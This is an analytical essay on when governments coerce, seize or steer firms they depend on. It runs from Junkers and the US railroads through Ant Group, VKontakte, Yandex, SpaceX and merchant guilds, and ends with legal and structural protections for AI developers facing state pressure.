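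In March 1933 Milch, a former Junkers employee, demanded that Junkers hand over the patents and remove several staff. Junkers refused. Police arrested three of his associates, including his son-in-law, under the emergency decree that followed the Reichstag fire. The authorities withheld aircraft orders, widened a treason investigation to include his son, and restricted his travel. In May the air ministry offered orders in return for the patents, and on June 2 Junkers signed them over.

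This did not satisfy Milch, who decided to remove Junkers altogether. Lawyers told a ministry meeting on October 3 that criminal charges would have no legal basis, but Milch threatened them anyway. On October 17 police arrested Junkers, who was 74, in Bavaria and drove him to Dessau, where his factory was. The president of the regional chamber of commerce, a Nazi appointee, told him that criminal proceedings would begin in the morning unless he agreed that night. At two in the morning he gave up 51 percent of the aircraft company.

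In the summer of 1934, Germany's supreme court refused to hear the treason case because of a lack of evidence, and its refusal seemed to invalidate the October agreement. In response, the air ministry had the law changed so that aircraft makers needed its permission to operate and the state could take them over for "reasonable compensation". Junkers died in February 1935 with the price of his remaining shares still unsettled.

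The company survived the loss of its founder, Junkers. The new chairman, Heinrich Koppenberg, had no experience of aviation but knew how to run an assembly line. By 1938 the company had more than 45,000 workers and was producing new designs such as the Ju 87 dive bomber. The state could use the patents and factory without Junkers, and most of his engineers stayed.

### How free German firms were under the Nazis

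Historians disagree about whether the seizure of Junkers's company was typical. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, compared the two economies and asked how to classify private ownership combined with central planning. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argued that private property remained more than a formality. They found that firms still had wide freedom to plan their own production and investment, and that the state generally respected freedom of contract. Even for war projects, it generally offered firms a choice of contracts instead of ordering them to build. Elsewhere, Buchheim argued that executives never took threats of nationalization seriously, because the regime would have lost more than it gained by carrying them out.

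In *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, Hayes (2009) accepts that the regime preferred inducements but thinks that Buchheim and Scherner ignore the fear behind them. He points to three cases that executives remembered: the state took over Junkers in 1933, made companies finance a synthetic fuel producer in 1934, and took iron ore fields from the steel industry in 1937 for a new state company, the Hermann-Göring-Werke. Göring ended the steel companies' resistance by threatening to prosecute their leaders for economic sabotage.

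Scherner noted that the Nazi regime rarely carried out its threats against firms after 1937. Hayes argues that this was because it no longer needed to. In October 1938, after Göring had threatened to put industry under a commissioner, a leading industrialist warned in a memorandum that if the state found business unsatisfactory, "an expropriation will not be avoidable". When the state set up an oil company in 1941 to exploit conquered territory, the firms it invited paid their share.

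Executives mostly feared losing business to a rival. IG Farben, the largest chemical company, was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibers, so the regime backed five competitors. The regime later wanted synthetic rubber produced at Auschwitz, and Hayes argues that IG Farben agreed partly to protect its monopoly. He does not offer this as an excuse, since in his view executives kept their free will even though their companies lost their autonomy.

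Hayes also looks at what companies wanted to do but could not. In 1939 the chemical company Degussa had three priority projects. An official refused permits and materials for two of them until 1942, and the third got little further. State influence could also work from inside a firm, a kind of capture that a count of seizures would not include. The chairmen of IG Farben and Degussa tried to cut spending in 1938 and 1939, but failed because their own division heads had government backing for expansion.

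Much testimony about Nazi coercion is suspect, since industrialists on trial after the war had reason to say they had no choice. Milch gave his account of Junkers when asked what happened to businesses that refused the state. The 1938 memorandum is better evidence because its author was not defending himself in court, though he may have exaggerated the danger to get his colleagues to cooperate. Hayes's argument is strongest for large firms, especially in chemicals, and he concedes that Buchheim and Scherner may be right about smaller ones. Buchheim and Scherner replied to Hayes, and he answered them, in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45* (2009).

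Hayes's evidence suggests that the rarity of seizures is a poor measure of how free the large firms were. In the decision rule, the regime's gain from crushing Junkers included d, the deterrent effect on everyone who saw it happen. When d is large, further punishment is unnecessary.

### The American railroads, 1917–20

President Woodrow Wilson took over the US railroads on December 28, 1917, and the government returned them to their owners 26 months later. The railroads carried most of the country's freight, and it could not fight a war without them. The companies had not refused the government anything, and after the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, five railroad executives formed a board to coordinate traffic voluntarily. But the companies were short of track, terminals and cars, partly because regulators had held down their rates while costs rose, and loaded freight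 cars piled up near the eastern ports.

Wilson had clear legal authority, unlike Truman in the steel case, because Congress had voted in 1916 to let the president take control of transport in wartime. In March 1918 Congress set each railroad's yearly payment, based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty.

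The treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the railroads as a single system and introduced standard designs for locomotives and cars. Wages and other costs rose faster than rates, and the government lost more than $1 billion. Railroad unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress voted to end it, by 250 to 150 in the House and 47 to 17 in the Senate. The government returned the lines to their private owners on March 1, 1920.

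When the owners got their railroads back, federal regulators had new powers to set minimum rates and take half of a railroad's profits above a fixed return. These rules applied to every railroad, so they were ordinary regulation. The takeover probably ended because the law set a deadline, the payments made delay expensive, and the owners had kept their shares and their influence in Congress, all protections that Junkers lacked.

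### Ten cases compared

The table lists these cases with those from communications and payments, and codes each firm as it was when it was least independent. An **independent** firm could refuse the government's next demand. In a **partly controlled** firm, the government had a continuing say over some matters and managers decided the rest. An **instrument** did what the government directed on everything the government cared about.

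| Firm | Why it was hard to replace | Main means of control | Time taken | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Its army and tax system in India | Conditions on loans and charters | 60 years, 1773–1833 | Instrument |
| Anglo-Persian, 1914 | Oil under British ownership | Majority stake and veto | Months | Partly controlled |
| US railroads, 1917 | Most of the country's freight | Wartime takeover | Days | Instrument |
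| US telephone companies, 1918 | The national network | Wartime takeover | Weeks | Instrument |
| General Electric, 1919 | The best long-distance transmitter | Appeal to patriotism | No lasting control | Independent |
| Junkers, 1931–33 | Patents and a large factory | Debt, then arrests | Two years | Instrument |
| IG Farben and Degussa, 1933–42 | Chemical expertise | Contracts, permits and threats | About five years | Partly controlled |
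| Telegraph companies, 1945–75 | Most international telegrams | Requests and promises of protection | Two months | Partly controlled |
| Qwest, 2001 | Its customers' call records | Requests | No lasting control | Independent |
| SWIFT, since 2001 | Nearly all its members' payment messages | Subpoenas and threats of sanctions | Fast after September 11 | Partly controlled |

Several codes are debatable. Buchheim and Scherner would presumably rate the two chemical companies as more independent, and Anglo-Persian might also deserve a more independent rating if its directors never used their veto. Qwest's code depends on its former chief executive's account. The ten cases also provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones would, because four date from the years around the First World War and two come from the same German regime.

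The bigger difficulty is how cases get into such a table. Suppose that 100 firms have been pivotal and governments took control of 10. Historians write about nine of the takeovers, because they are dramatic, but about only three of the 90 firms that governments left alone. In these histories, the state took control in nine of 12 cases, or 75 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. A takeover is also itself a reason to call a firm indispensable in hindsight. Kobrin's low figure for expropriations in developing countries avoids this bias because it is a share of all foreign-owned firms.

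The bias can also run the other way, because secret control leaves little evidence. A researcher in 1960 would have classified the telegraph companies as independent, since hardly anyone knew they were giving telegrams to the government.

A fairer test would list every firm a government relied on at a given date and track what happened to each. For the Royal Navy in 1910, that list would include the oil company Shell. It was much larger than Anglo-Persian and sold fuel to the navy, yet the government never bought a controlling stake in it.

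The table therefore cannot show how likely a pivotal firm is to lose its independence. It also cannot separate the effect of being pivotal from that of war, because nine of the ten cases involved war, rearmament or intelligence work, and it includes no replaceable firms for comparison. It does show that cooperation did not always protect a firm from a takeover, since the railroads and the telephone companies were already cooperating when they were taken over. Nor were takeovers always permanent. The government, which still had to get its plans through Congress, returned both industries to their owners, who had received regular payments throughout.

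## Technology firms in China and Russia

Companies in China and Russia can seldom count on a legislature or a court to protect them as Congress protected the owners of the American railroads. Both governments have nonetheless left most of their large technology firms in private hands, though not always with their founders.

### Ant Group's halted share sale

Jack Ma co-founded Alibaba, China's largest online shopping company, and controlled its affiliate Ant Group. More than 730 million people a month used Ant's app, Alipay, which offered payments, loans, investments and insurance, according to Deccan Herald. In autumn 2020, Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Its expected valuation of about $310 billion exceeded that of each of China's four big state-owned banks (McGregor 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*).

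At a Shanghai conference of bankers and regulators on October 24, Ma criticized the "outdated supervision" of finance, according to *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020). Verdict quotes him as saying, "We cannot regulate the future with yesterday's means." Regulators summoned Ma on November 2 and published draft rules for online lenders the same day. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange halted the share sale.

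In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Days later, the central bank told Ant to become a financial holding company, which would be supervised more like a bank. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6. Regulators fined Ant another 7.1 billion yuan that July. A share buyback announced at the same time valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

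The state also acquired small holdings with special rights. A company owned by the Hangzhou city government took 10 percent of Ant's consumer lending arm, and a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. As with the golden share at US Steel, the rights attached to these stakes matter more than their size. A 1 percent stake in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

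The pressure eased as China's economy slowed and the government wanted private investment again. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders. A law promoting the private economy followed that spring, but Ma did not regain control of Ant.

### Punishment or financial regulation

Ant's lending gave regulators a good reason to act. Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged on its own books, while banks and other investors carried most of the rest. A company that chooses the borrowers and collects fees, but bears few of the losses, has a reason to lend too freely. The draft rules would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of any loan made jointly with a bank. Deccan Herald reports that the banking regulator had discussed new rules in September and that tighter supervision of financial holding companies was due on November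 1, so the concern predated Ma's speech.

The timing is harder to explain this way. Before that week, Ant had obtained approval from all the main government departments in less than a month, according to Forkast. The exchange said that changes in financial supervision might leave Ant unable to meet the listing requirements (Shi, 2020), but officials had known those changes were coming when they approved the sale. *Jack Ma Pays Price* (Hu, 2020) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Xi personally stopped the sale, reportedly out of anger at the speech.

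Later events support both explanations. In April 2021 regulators summoned 13 other companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, and told them to reform their financial businesses. This is consistent with ordinary regulation, but a government worried about rival centers of power would also want to restrain all of these companies. Regulation probably explains most of what officials required of Ant, and the speech probably explains why they acted so abruptly. Ma's loss of control looks more like punishment, since the lending rules did not depend on who held the voting rights.

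Halting the sale did the government little harm, because Alipay kept working throughout. Officials could punish the owners without losing the service, so the public's dependence on Alipay gave Ma almost no protection.

### VKontakte

Pavel Durov founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in 2006. After a disputed parliamentary election in December 2011, the FSB, Russia's security service, asked him to close opposition groups on the site. He refused and posted a picture of a dog with its tongue out. Armed police came to his apartment, but he kept his job.

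In April 2013 an investment fund, United Capital Partners, bought 48 percent of VKontakte from Durov's co-founders. The same month, police searched the company's offices over an allegation that Durov had hit a traffic officer with a car, which he denied. In December, by Durov's account, the FSB demanded the personal data of people running Ukrainian protest groups. He refused again and sold his 12 percent stake, which passed to an associate of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov and then to Usmanov's internet company, Mail.ru. VKontakte dismissed Durov in April 2014, a few days after he published the FSB's demands.

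The dispute was partly an ordinary fight between shareholders. United Capital Partners denied acting for the Kremlin and complained that Durov was neglecting VKontakte to build his messaging service, Telegram. But the fund's head sat on the board of the state oil company Rosneft, and Durov's departure gave the FSB a more cooperative company without the state formally seizing it.

Usmanov's group controlled VK until December 2021, when companies tied to the state gas company Gazprom took over. The son of a senior Kremlin official became chief executive. Since September 2025, phones sold in Russia have had to come with VK's messaging app, Max.

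### Yandex

The state moved more slowly with Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and had a Dutch parent company. In 2009 Yandex sold a golden share to the state-controlled bank Sberbank for one euro. The share let Sberbank veto the sale of more than 25 percent of the company but gave it no say in daily business.

In 2019 a member of the Russian parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20 percent. Yandex's share price fell sharply, an indication of what might happen if the company did not make concessions, and it negotiated. A new foundation took over the golden share and could veto holdings above 10 percent and certain deals involving Russians' personal data. It could also name two of the 12 directors and, in some circumstances, temporarily replace the management of the Russian business. The sponsor then withdrew his bill.

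The Russian state could shape the news that Yandex displayed. A law in force since 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false stories unless the stories came from registered media outlets, so Yandex showed only those outlets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a former head of Yandex's news service accused the company of hiding the war from its users. Yandex sold the service to VKontakte's owner that September.

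The European Union sanctioned Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh, in June 2022, and he resigned. In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the Russian business to its managers and a group of private investors, including a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. The agreed price was 475 billion rubles ($5.2 billion). Yandex had been worth about $30 billion in late 2021, and Russian rules required many foreign sellers to accept at most half of market value. The war and sanctions forced this sale more than any refusal by Yandex did, so it is weak evidence that being indispensable leads a state to seize a firm.

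### Control over Chinese AI developers

The Chinese government exerts control over what AI developers' models may say, which chips they buy, where their staff travel and who invests in them. Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, many of them political, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set that it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject. These rules on political content apply to every developer, but an official could single out one company by delaying its registration.

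Guidance on chips is less formal. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that the US government still allowed, and reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for one of these chips. In January 2026 the Chinese government reportedly let several large companies buy the more powerful H200. Because officials approve purchases case by case, each developer's computing power depends partly on their goodwill. Official guidance can also slow research. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei chips, but technical problems delayed the model and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

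China's travel limits on AI staff began at DeepSeek, and other firms have since asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that important staff at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval to go abroad. By late September, the requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

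Published rules now support these informal limits. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes border rules that took effect on September 15. Officials can stop a citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The internet regulator said the measures would not affect ordinary travelers.

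The Chinese government can still block the sale of an AI company that has moved abroad. Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as writing reports, began in China but moved to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company. On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under investment rules dating from 2021. By August, Meta was fully undoing the $2 billion deal (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance reportedly now need approval before they accept American investment (InternetUA, *Meta має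 намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів*, 2026).

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept formal control of his company. The Standard reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first funding round, but that investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The only exception was a national AI investment fund. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* reports that the fund invested 1 billion yuan directly, with voting rights and no ban on selling. At a valuation of 330 billion yuan, that would buy about 0.3 percent of the company, far too little to outvote Liang. Even so, DeepSeek exempted the state from harsh terms that it had enough willing investors to impose on everyone else.

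### The case for steering

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize AI developers because it already has many ways to direct them. State-owned companies can build computing centers and buy AI services, and officials can set standards and draw private firms into national projects. A takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. The article calls it a paradox that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can but cannot order a company to produce leading research.

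A hypothetical example shows why a powerful state might prefer steering a private developer to owning it. Suppose the developer's work is worth 100 to the state. Through licenses and informal pressure, the state gets 90 of that at a cost of 5, leaving 85. If the state owned the developer, it would get all of the output, but that output would be worth only 70, so the state does better to leave the developer private. If the developer resisted and steering secured only 60, the state would be left with 55 and would do better to take over.

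One of the Cairo Review's conditions for nationalization in China is that a developer becomes strategically indispensable while resisting official guidance. The others are a serious safety or political incident, a war or acute crisis, an American breakthrough, and loss of control over computing power, for example because developers use clusters abroad. Even under these conditions, the article predicts tighter licensing and compulsory access before any formal seizure. On this view, being indispensable does not endanger a company in China as long as it cooperates.

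The travel restrictions complicate the argument about talent. If researchers cannot leave the country, the state risks less by taking over their employer, though they could still move to another Chinese company or stop working so hard. The restrictions may also push ambitious people to leave the country early in their careers, before officials consider them important, according to InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg report.

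The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work, in contrast to the Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency. A senior US official, however, told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Both claims are hard to verify because such work would be secret.

### How quickly protection ended

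| Firm | Period measured | Time | Owners afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ma's speech to the halted sale | 10 days | Mostly the same private shareholders |
| VKontakte | Durov's refusal over Ukrainian groups to his dismissal | 4 months | Usmanov's group and an investment fund |
| Yandex | First golden share to the sale | 15 years | Managers and private investors |

Ant was by far the most valuable of the three, and the government acted against it fastest. Officials could already stop Ant from selling shares by withholding their approval. Durov first refused the FSB in 2011, so he lasted longer than the table suggests. His popularity may have protected him for two years, or his opponents may have needed that time to find a willing buyer for his partners' shares.

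Private ownership can also be useful to a government, because private investors supply the money and a company that is not state-owned may find it easier to sell abroad. In Russia, the new owners of VKontakte and Yandex depended on the state's goodwill for their other businesses, much as Fiat did when it controlled Italian newspapers.

Russia kept the websites and most of their users but lost some of the people who built them. Durov left the country and turned Telegram into a service with about a billion users. Volozh's remaining company, renamed Nebius, now builds AI data centers and has signed contracts worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and Meta. China's travel rules make it harder for the country's AI researchers to leave and build companies abroad.

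## What has kept some indispensable firms independent

SpaceX is probably the best recent case for the view that being indispensable protects a firm. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and satellite company, quarreled publicly with the US president in June 2025 and kept both the company and its government contracts. Jack Ma and Pavel Durov, by contrast, lost control of companies that millions of people used every day.

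### SpaceX and the threat to its contracts

Shortly after leaving his post as a presidential adviser, Musk attacked President Trump's tax and spending bill. On June 5, 2025, Trump threatened to cut SpaceX's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately", then withdrew the threat a few hours later. Associated Press' *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule amid feud* (2025) explains that only Dragon could carry crews to the International Space Station from the United States. Boeing's Starliner had flown astronauts once, and that flight went so badly that they returned on a Dragon. NASA's other option was Russia's Soyuz.

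Either threat would have hurt the side that carried it out. NASA would have had to rely on Russia, and SpaceX would have lost its largest customer. The US government supplied 24.2 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2024, according to the filing quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026).

The administration then looked into whether it could do without SpaceX. According to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*, the White House told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of about $22 billion in contracts so that Trump could quickly retaliate if he chose. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked agencies for a "scorecard" on each contract, listing its value and any viable competitors, in effect an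 estimate of the switching cost. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to defense or to NASA, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

SpaceX has won at least $10 billion in new contracts since Musk left the government, according to a left-leaning nonprofit cited in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* (Novelly, 2026).

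SpaceX's protection depended on the kind of penalty Trump had threatened, which was canceling its contracts. A government that does this has to bear the cost of replacing the supplier, so an indispensable supplier is safer from this penalty than from ones that leave its service running. China halted Ant's share sale while Alipay kept working, and Trump could have pursued Musk's other companies while SpaceX kept launching rockets.

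The comparison with Anthropic also supports the view that being indispensable protects a firm. Anthropic's chief executive and Musk both criticized the administration, which excluded Anthropic, saying it could be replaced, but kept Musk's company, which it could not replace. But Musk had also been a close ally of Trump, who may have wanted him back.

### Surviving contracts and independent policy

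The 2025 feud between Trump and Musk reveals little about whether SpaceX can refuse the government, because SpaceX had not refused any request from Trump. They quarreled over a spending bill, which Trump signed on July 4 despite Musk's objections. By the autumn of 2026 they were allies again. The Pentagon gave Musk a role in deciding which weapons to build (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build*), and Trump promised to "protect" him from Democratic investigations. Musk now had a larger stake in the government's success, which is closer to co-optation than to independence, though he plainly gained influence over the government too.

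An episode from October 2026 comes closer to a real refusal. *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026), citing Politico, reports that SpaceX declined to launch three future satellite missions for the Space Force and that no other company offered to take them. But SpaceX was retiring its Falcon 9 rocket in favor of the larger Starship for commercial reasons, and it was not objecting to anything the military planned to do.

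The same month, Ukraine's military lost part of its access to Starshield, a satellite network that the Pentagon funds and SpaceX operates, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites sources who say the decision was Musk's, while Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites sources who say the order came from the administration. It is therefore unclear whether the owner of one company limited how a foreign army could fight or SpaceX did what the White House told it to do, so the episode cannot yet count as evidence for either view of pivotal firms.

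The government has tried to make SpaceX easier to replace. During the feud, officials urged Rocket Lab, Stoke Space and Blue Origin to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster, according to a Washington Post report cited by KMJ. In November 2026 the Pentagon conditionally committed to lend Rocket Lab $150 million. Progress has been slow, with SpaceX making nearly 94 percent of US orbital launches in 2025 and about 90 percent in 2026, by one count that Novelly cites. A rocket company's lead can protect it for years, but AI developers are usually only months ahead of one another.

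### How medieval merchants restrained rulers

Most suppliers are easier to replace than SpaceX. A foreign merchant in a medieval trading city was one of many, and the local ruler could seize the merchant's goods or let a mob take them. In 1994 the economists Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued that merchants solved this problem by forming guilds. Greif restated the argument in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

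In the model, a ruler taxes foreign trade and pays to protect the merchants. The ruler can save money by leaving some of them unprotected, and a cheated merchant can respond only by staying away in future. When few merchants come, each adds a lot of trade, so the ruler wants to keep them all. As more come, each adds less. At the most profitable volume of trade, cheating a few merchants and losing their future trade barely reduces the ruler's profit.

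Let x be the number of merchants, f(x) the yearly value of their trade, and f′(x) the extra trade that one more merchant brings. The ruler takes a share t of the trade in tax and spends a share p on protection. A yearly income that begins next year is worth m times its yearly amount today. If only cheated merchants stay away, the ruler will treat everyone honestly only if

p f(x) ≤ m (t − p) x f′(x)

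The left side reflects what the ruler saves by cheating, and the right side reflects the future revenue lost. At the most profitable volume, f′(x) is zero, so the right side is zero and the ruler cheats. Word of mouth doesn't solve the problem, because even if ten merchants leave for each one cheated, the ruler loses very little revenue.

Now suppose a guild can call all the merchants away, and that its chance of discovering the abuse is at least as large as the share of merchants cheated. The ruler then risks the average merchant's trade instead of the last merchant's, and honesty pays if

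p ≤ m (t − p)

In an invented example, f(x) is 20x − x²/10, which peaks at 1,000 when 100 merchants come. Tax is 10 percent and protection costs 5 percent, so the ruler nets 50 a year. The value of m is 9. The ruler considers cheating one merchant, and the guild has a 1 percent chance of finding out.

| What happens after the ruler cheats one merchant | Saved now | Expected future loss |
|---|---|---|
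| Only that merchant stays away | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| The guild calls a boycott if it finds out, and all obey | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| The guild calls a boycott if it finds out, but 94 keep trading | 0.5 | 0.016 |

A boycott that every merchant obeys makes cheating unprofitable for the ruler. The last row shows why obedience is hard to get. Merchants who keep trading during a boycott are scarce and valuable, so the ruler can credibly promise to treat them well. In this example, up to 94 merchants could trade safely without the guild, and a boycott that so many ignored would hardly deter a ruler. A guild therefore needs some way to punish members who break a boycott, such as taking away profitable privileges at home. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) disagrees, arguing that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not need to enforce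 boycotts internally.

### What happened when merchants left

The best evidence comes from Bruges, because German merchants confronted the city several times with different degrees of organization. In 1280 they joined most of the other foreign traders in moving their business to Aardenburg. Bruges negotiated, and the merchants returned two years later. The city then kept its promises to the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but went on cheating the Germans, whose local association could not discipline merchants in their home towns.

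The German towns gradually acquired that power. In 1284 they stopped selling food to Norway, whose people had plundered a German ship, and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the others shut its merchants out of all their foreign trading stations. The Germans boycotted Bruges on their own from 1307 to 1309, and this time the city respected the agreement. In another boycott, begun in 1358, the towns' league, the Hansa, threatened to permanently expel any member that disobeyed. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break ranks, but Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

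A boycott could also fail. The ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants in 1340, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later the ban led the ruler to promise compensation and good treatment. He did not keep the promise, and robbers killed many of the merchants who came back.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject the general theory. They argue that most merchant guilds were local and held monopolies at home, which rulers granted in return for loans, fixed payments and military help. Large trading centers usually had half a dozen foreign guilds, which fought each other over privileges and were unlikely to boycott together when a ruler cheated only one of them. The evidence from Bruges supports both sides, because the foreign guilds acted together in 1280 but the city could still single out the Germans afterward. In Dessí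 and Ogilvie's account, many guilds gained security by becoming useful to the ruler, which amounts to co-optation.

AI developers are in some ways closer to these merchants than to SpaceX. If one developer refuses to allow a use, another can supply it, as OpenAI did on the day the government moved against Anthropic. If every leading developer refused the same use, or promised to stop selling to a government that punished any of them, the government would find it much harder to switch suppliers. Employees and trade associations backed Anthropic in court, but none of its rivals stopped selling to the Pentagon.

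A joint refusal would be risky. Competitors who agree not to sell can break antitrust law, which is enforced by the government they refuse to supply. Officials could also offer one developer very good terms to defect, as Bruges did with Cologne. A group strong enough to restrain a government can also abuse its strength, as the Hansa did when it later crushed rival traders. Voters would have good reason to worry about a cartel of AI companies that could withhold its products from an elected government.

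### Google's exit from mainland China

A company that cannot organize its industry may still be able to leave the country. Google opened a censored Chinese search site, Google.cn, in January 2006 because it believed the benefits of wider access to information outweighed its discomfort about censoring results. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers in China had attacked it and more than twenty other American companies. It had also found that outsiders were reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists, and it announced that it would no longer censor its results.

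In March 2010, Google began redirecting mainland Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. In a statement that day, Google (2010) reported that Chinese officials had called self-censorship a "non-negotiable legal requirement". It also said that executives in the United States had made all the decisions and that nobody in China should be held responsible. Google had seen the danger to local employees that Russia later exploited over the Navalny app. But it kept its research staff in China and planned to keep some sales staff, which left them within the government's reach.

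Google gave up its mainland search site in China, which had the most internet users of any country, although its position there was already weak. In its March statement, Google complained that China had persistently blocked YouTube, Google Docs and Blogger over the previous year, and acknowledged that China could block the Hong Kong site at any time. By 2014 China had blocked Google's search engine and most of its other services. But the exit freed Google from censoring its own results, so it kept its independence on that question.

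Google's withdrawal did not change Chinese censorship policy. China had a domestic search engine, Baidu, so it could replace Google easily. Rebecca MacKinnon, an expert on the Chinese internet, said that Baidu had consistently censored political results much more thoroughly than Google.cn, according to CECC's *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet Open in Response to Google*. Users who moved to Baidu therefore probably saw fewer political results than they had on Google.cn.

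Google could also leave China because it was based elsewhere. An American developer that wanted to escape the US government's control would have to move its models, chips and researchers past US export controls.

### Protections for AI developers

Under the earlier decision rule, a state coerces a firm when the coercion cost c is less than min(G, s) + d, where G is the value of the refused use, s is the switching cost and d is the benefit of deterring other suppliers. Each protection below changes at least one of these terms.

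**Court review** raises c, because officials have to defend their reasons and may lose. A fast ruling also lowers d, since other suppliers fear a penalty less if a judge suspends it within weeks. This protection is uncertain, as Anthropic's win before one court and loss before another show. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and officials can impose a second penalty while a company is fighting the first. Review can also weaken control over a dangerous model. If a judge suspends an order to withdraw the model, attackers can use it while the case continues. Courts could leave emergency orders in force and hear the cases quickly, but then the company would bear the loss whenever officials were wrong.

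**Clear statutes** make it harder for officials to act outside them. They also lower d if they require officials to apply one test to every developer, because that makes it harder to single out a critic for punishment. They fail when officials can use a different law, as Commerce did with export controls, or when a court reads a word like "manipulate" very broadly. Of the bills before Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act goes furthest in this direction. Its drawback is that an official with worrying but ambiguous test results might be unable to prove an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to wait while the model stayed on sale.

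**Published records of government demands** raise the political part of c and give courts something to examine. Officials can keep a demand out of these records by classifying it or making it by phone. Publication can also help attackers, who could learn where to look, for example, from an early record of a government request that a developer fix a way around a model's safeguards. Delaying publication by some months would reduce that danger, but it would also let officials keep a demand secret until the dispute was over.

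These three protections work better together. Suppose G is 100, s is 200, d is zero and c starts at 40. Court review that adds 30 to c would not stop the state alone, and neither would published records that add 35. Together they raise c to 105, and the state accepts the refusal. If officials also gain 20 from deterring other suppliers, they will still coerce the firm.

**Having several independently owned suppliers** lowers s because the state can buy elsewhere. This protects the firm, but it also means the firm's refusal won't stop the state from getting what it wants. The protection fails if officials care mainly about deterrence, and it depends on the suppliers being independent of one another. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI and whose founder is an ally of the president. More developers at the frontier would also mean more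 companies able to build a dangerous model and more places from which someone could steal one.

**Operations in several countries** raise c by giving a firm income, computing power and political allies that its home government does not control. SpaceX got about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from its home government, so it was less exposed than a pure defense contractor. But the June export letter covered Anthropic's users everywhere, and each new country adds a government that can threaten the firm's staff there. Keeping copies of a model in several countries also makes it harder for any one government to shut the model down if it proves dangerous.

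**Staff who can leave** reduce how much of G a government can gain by coercion, but they do not protect a model that already exists, and their leverage will shrink as AI does more of the research. Officials can also restrict travel, as China does. Departing researchers take knowledge of dangerous capabilities with them, possibly to a less careful company. The people who object most strongly to a government's demands may also be the ones who work hardest on safety. If they resign, the model remains, and fewer people there will be willing to question how the government uses it.
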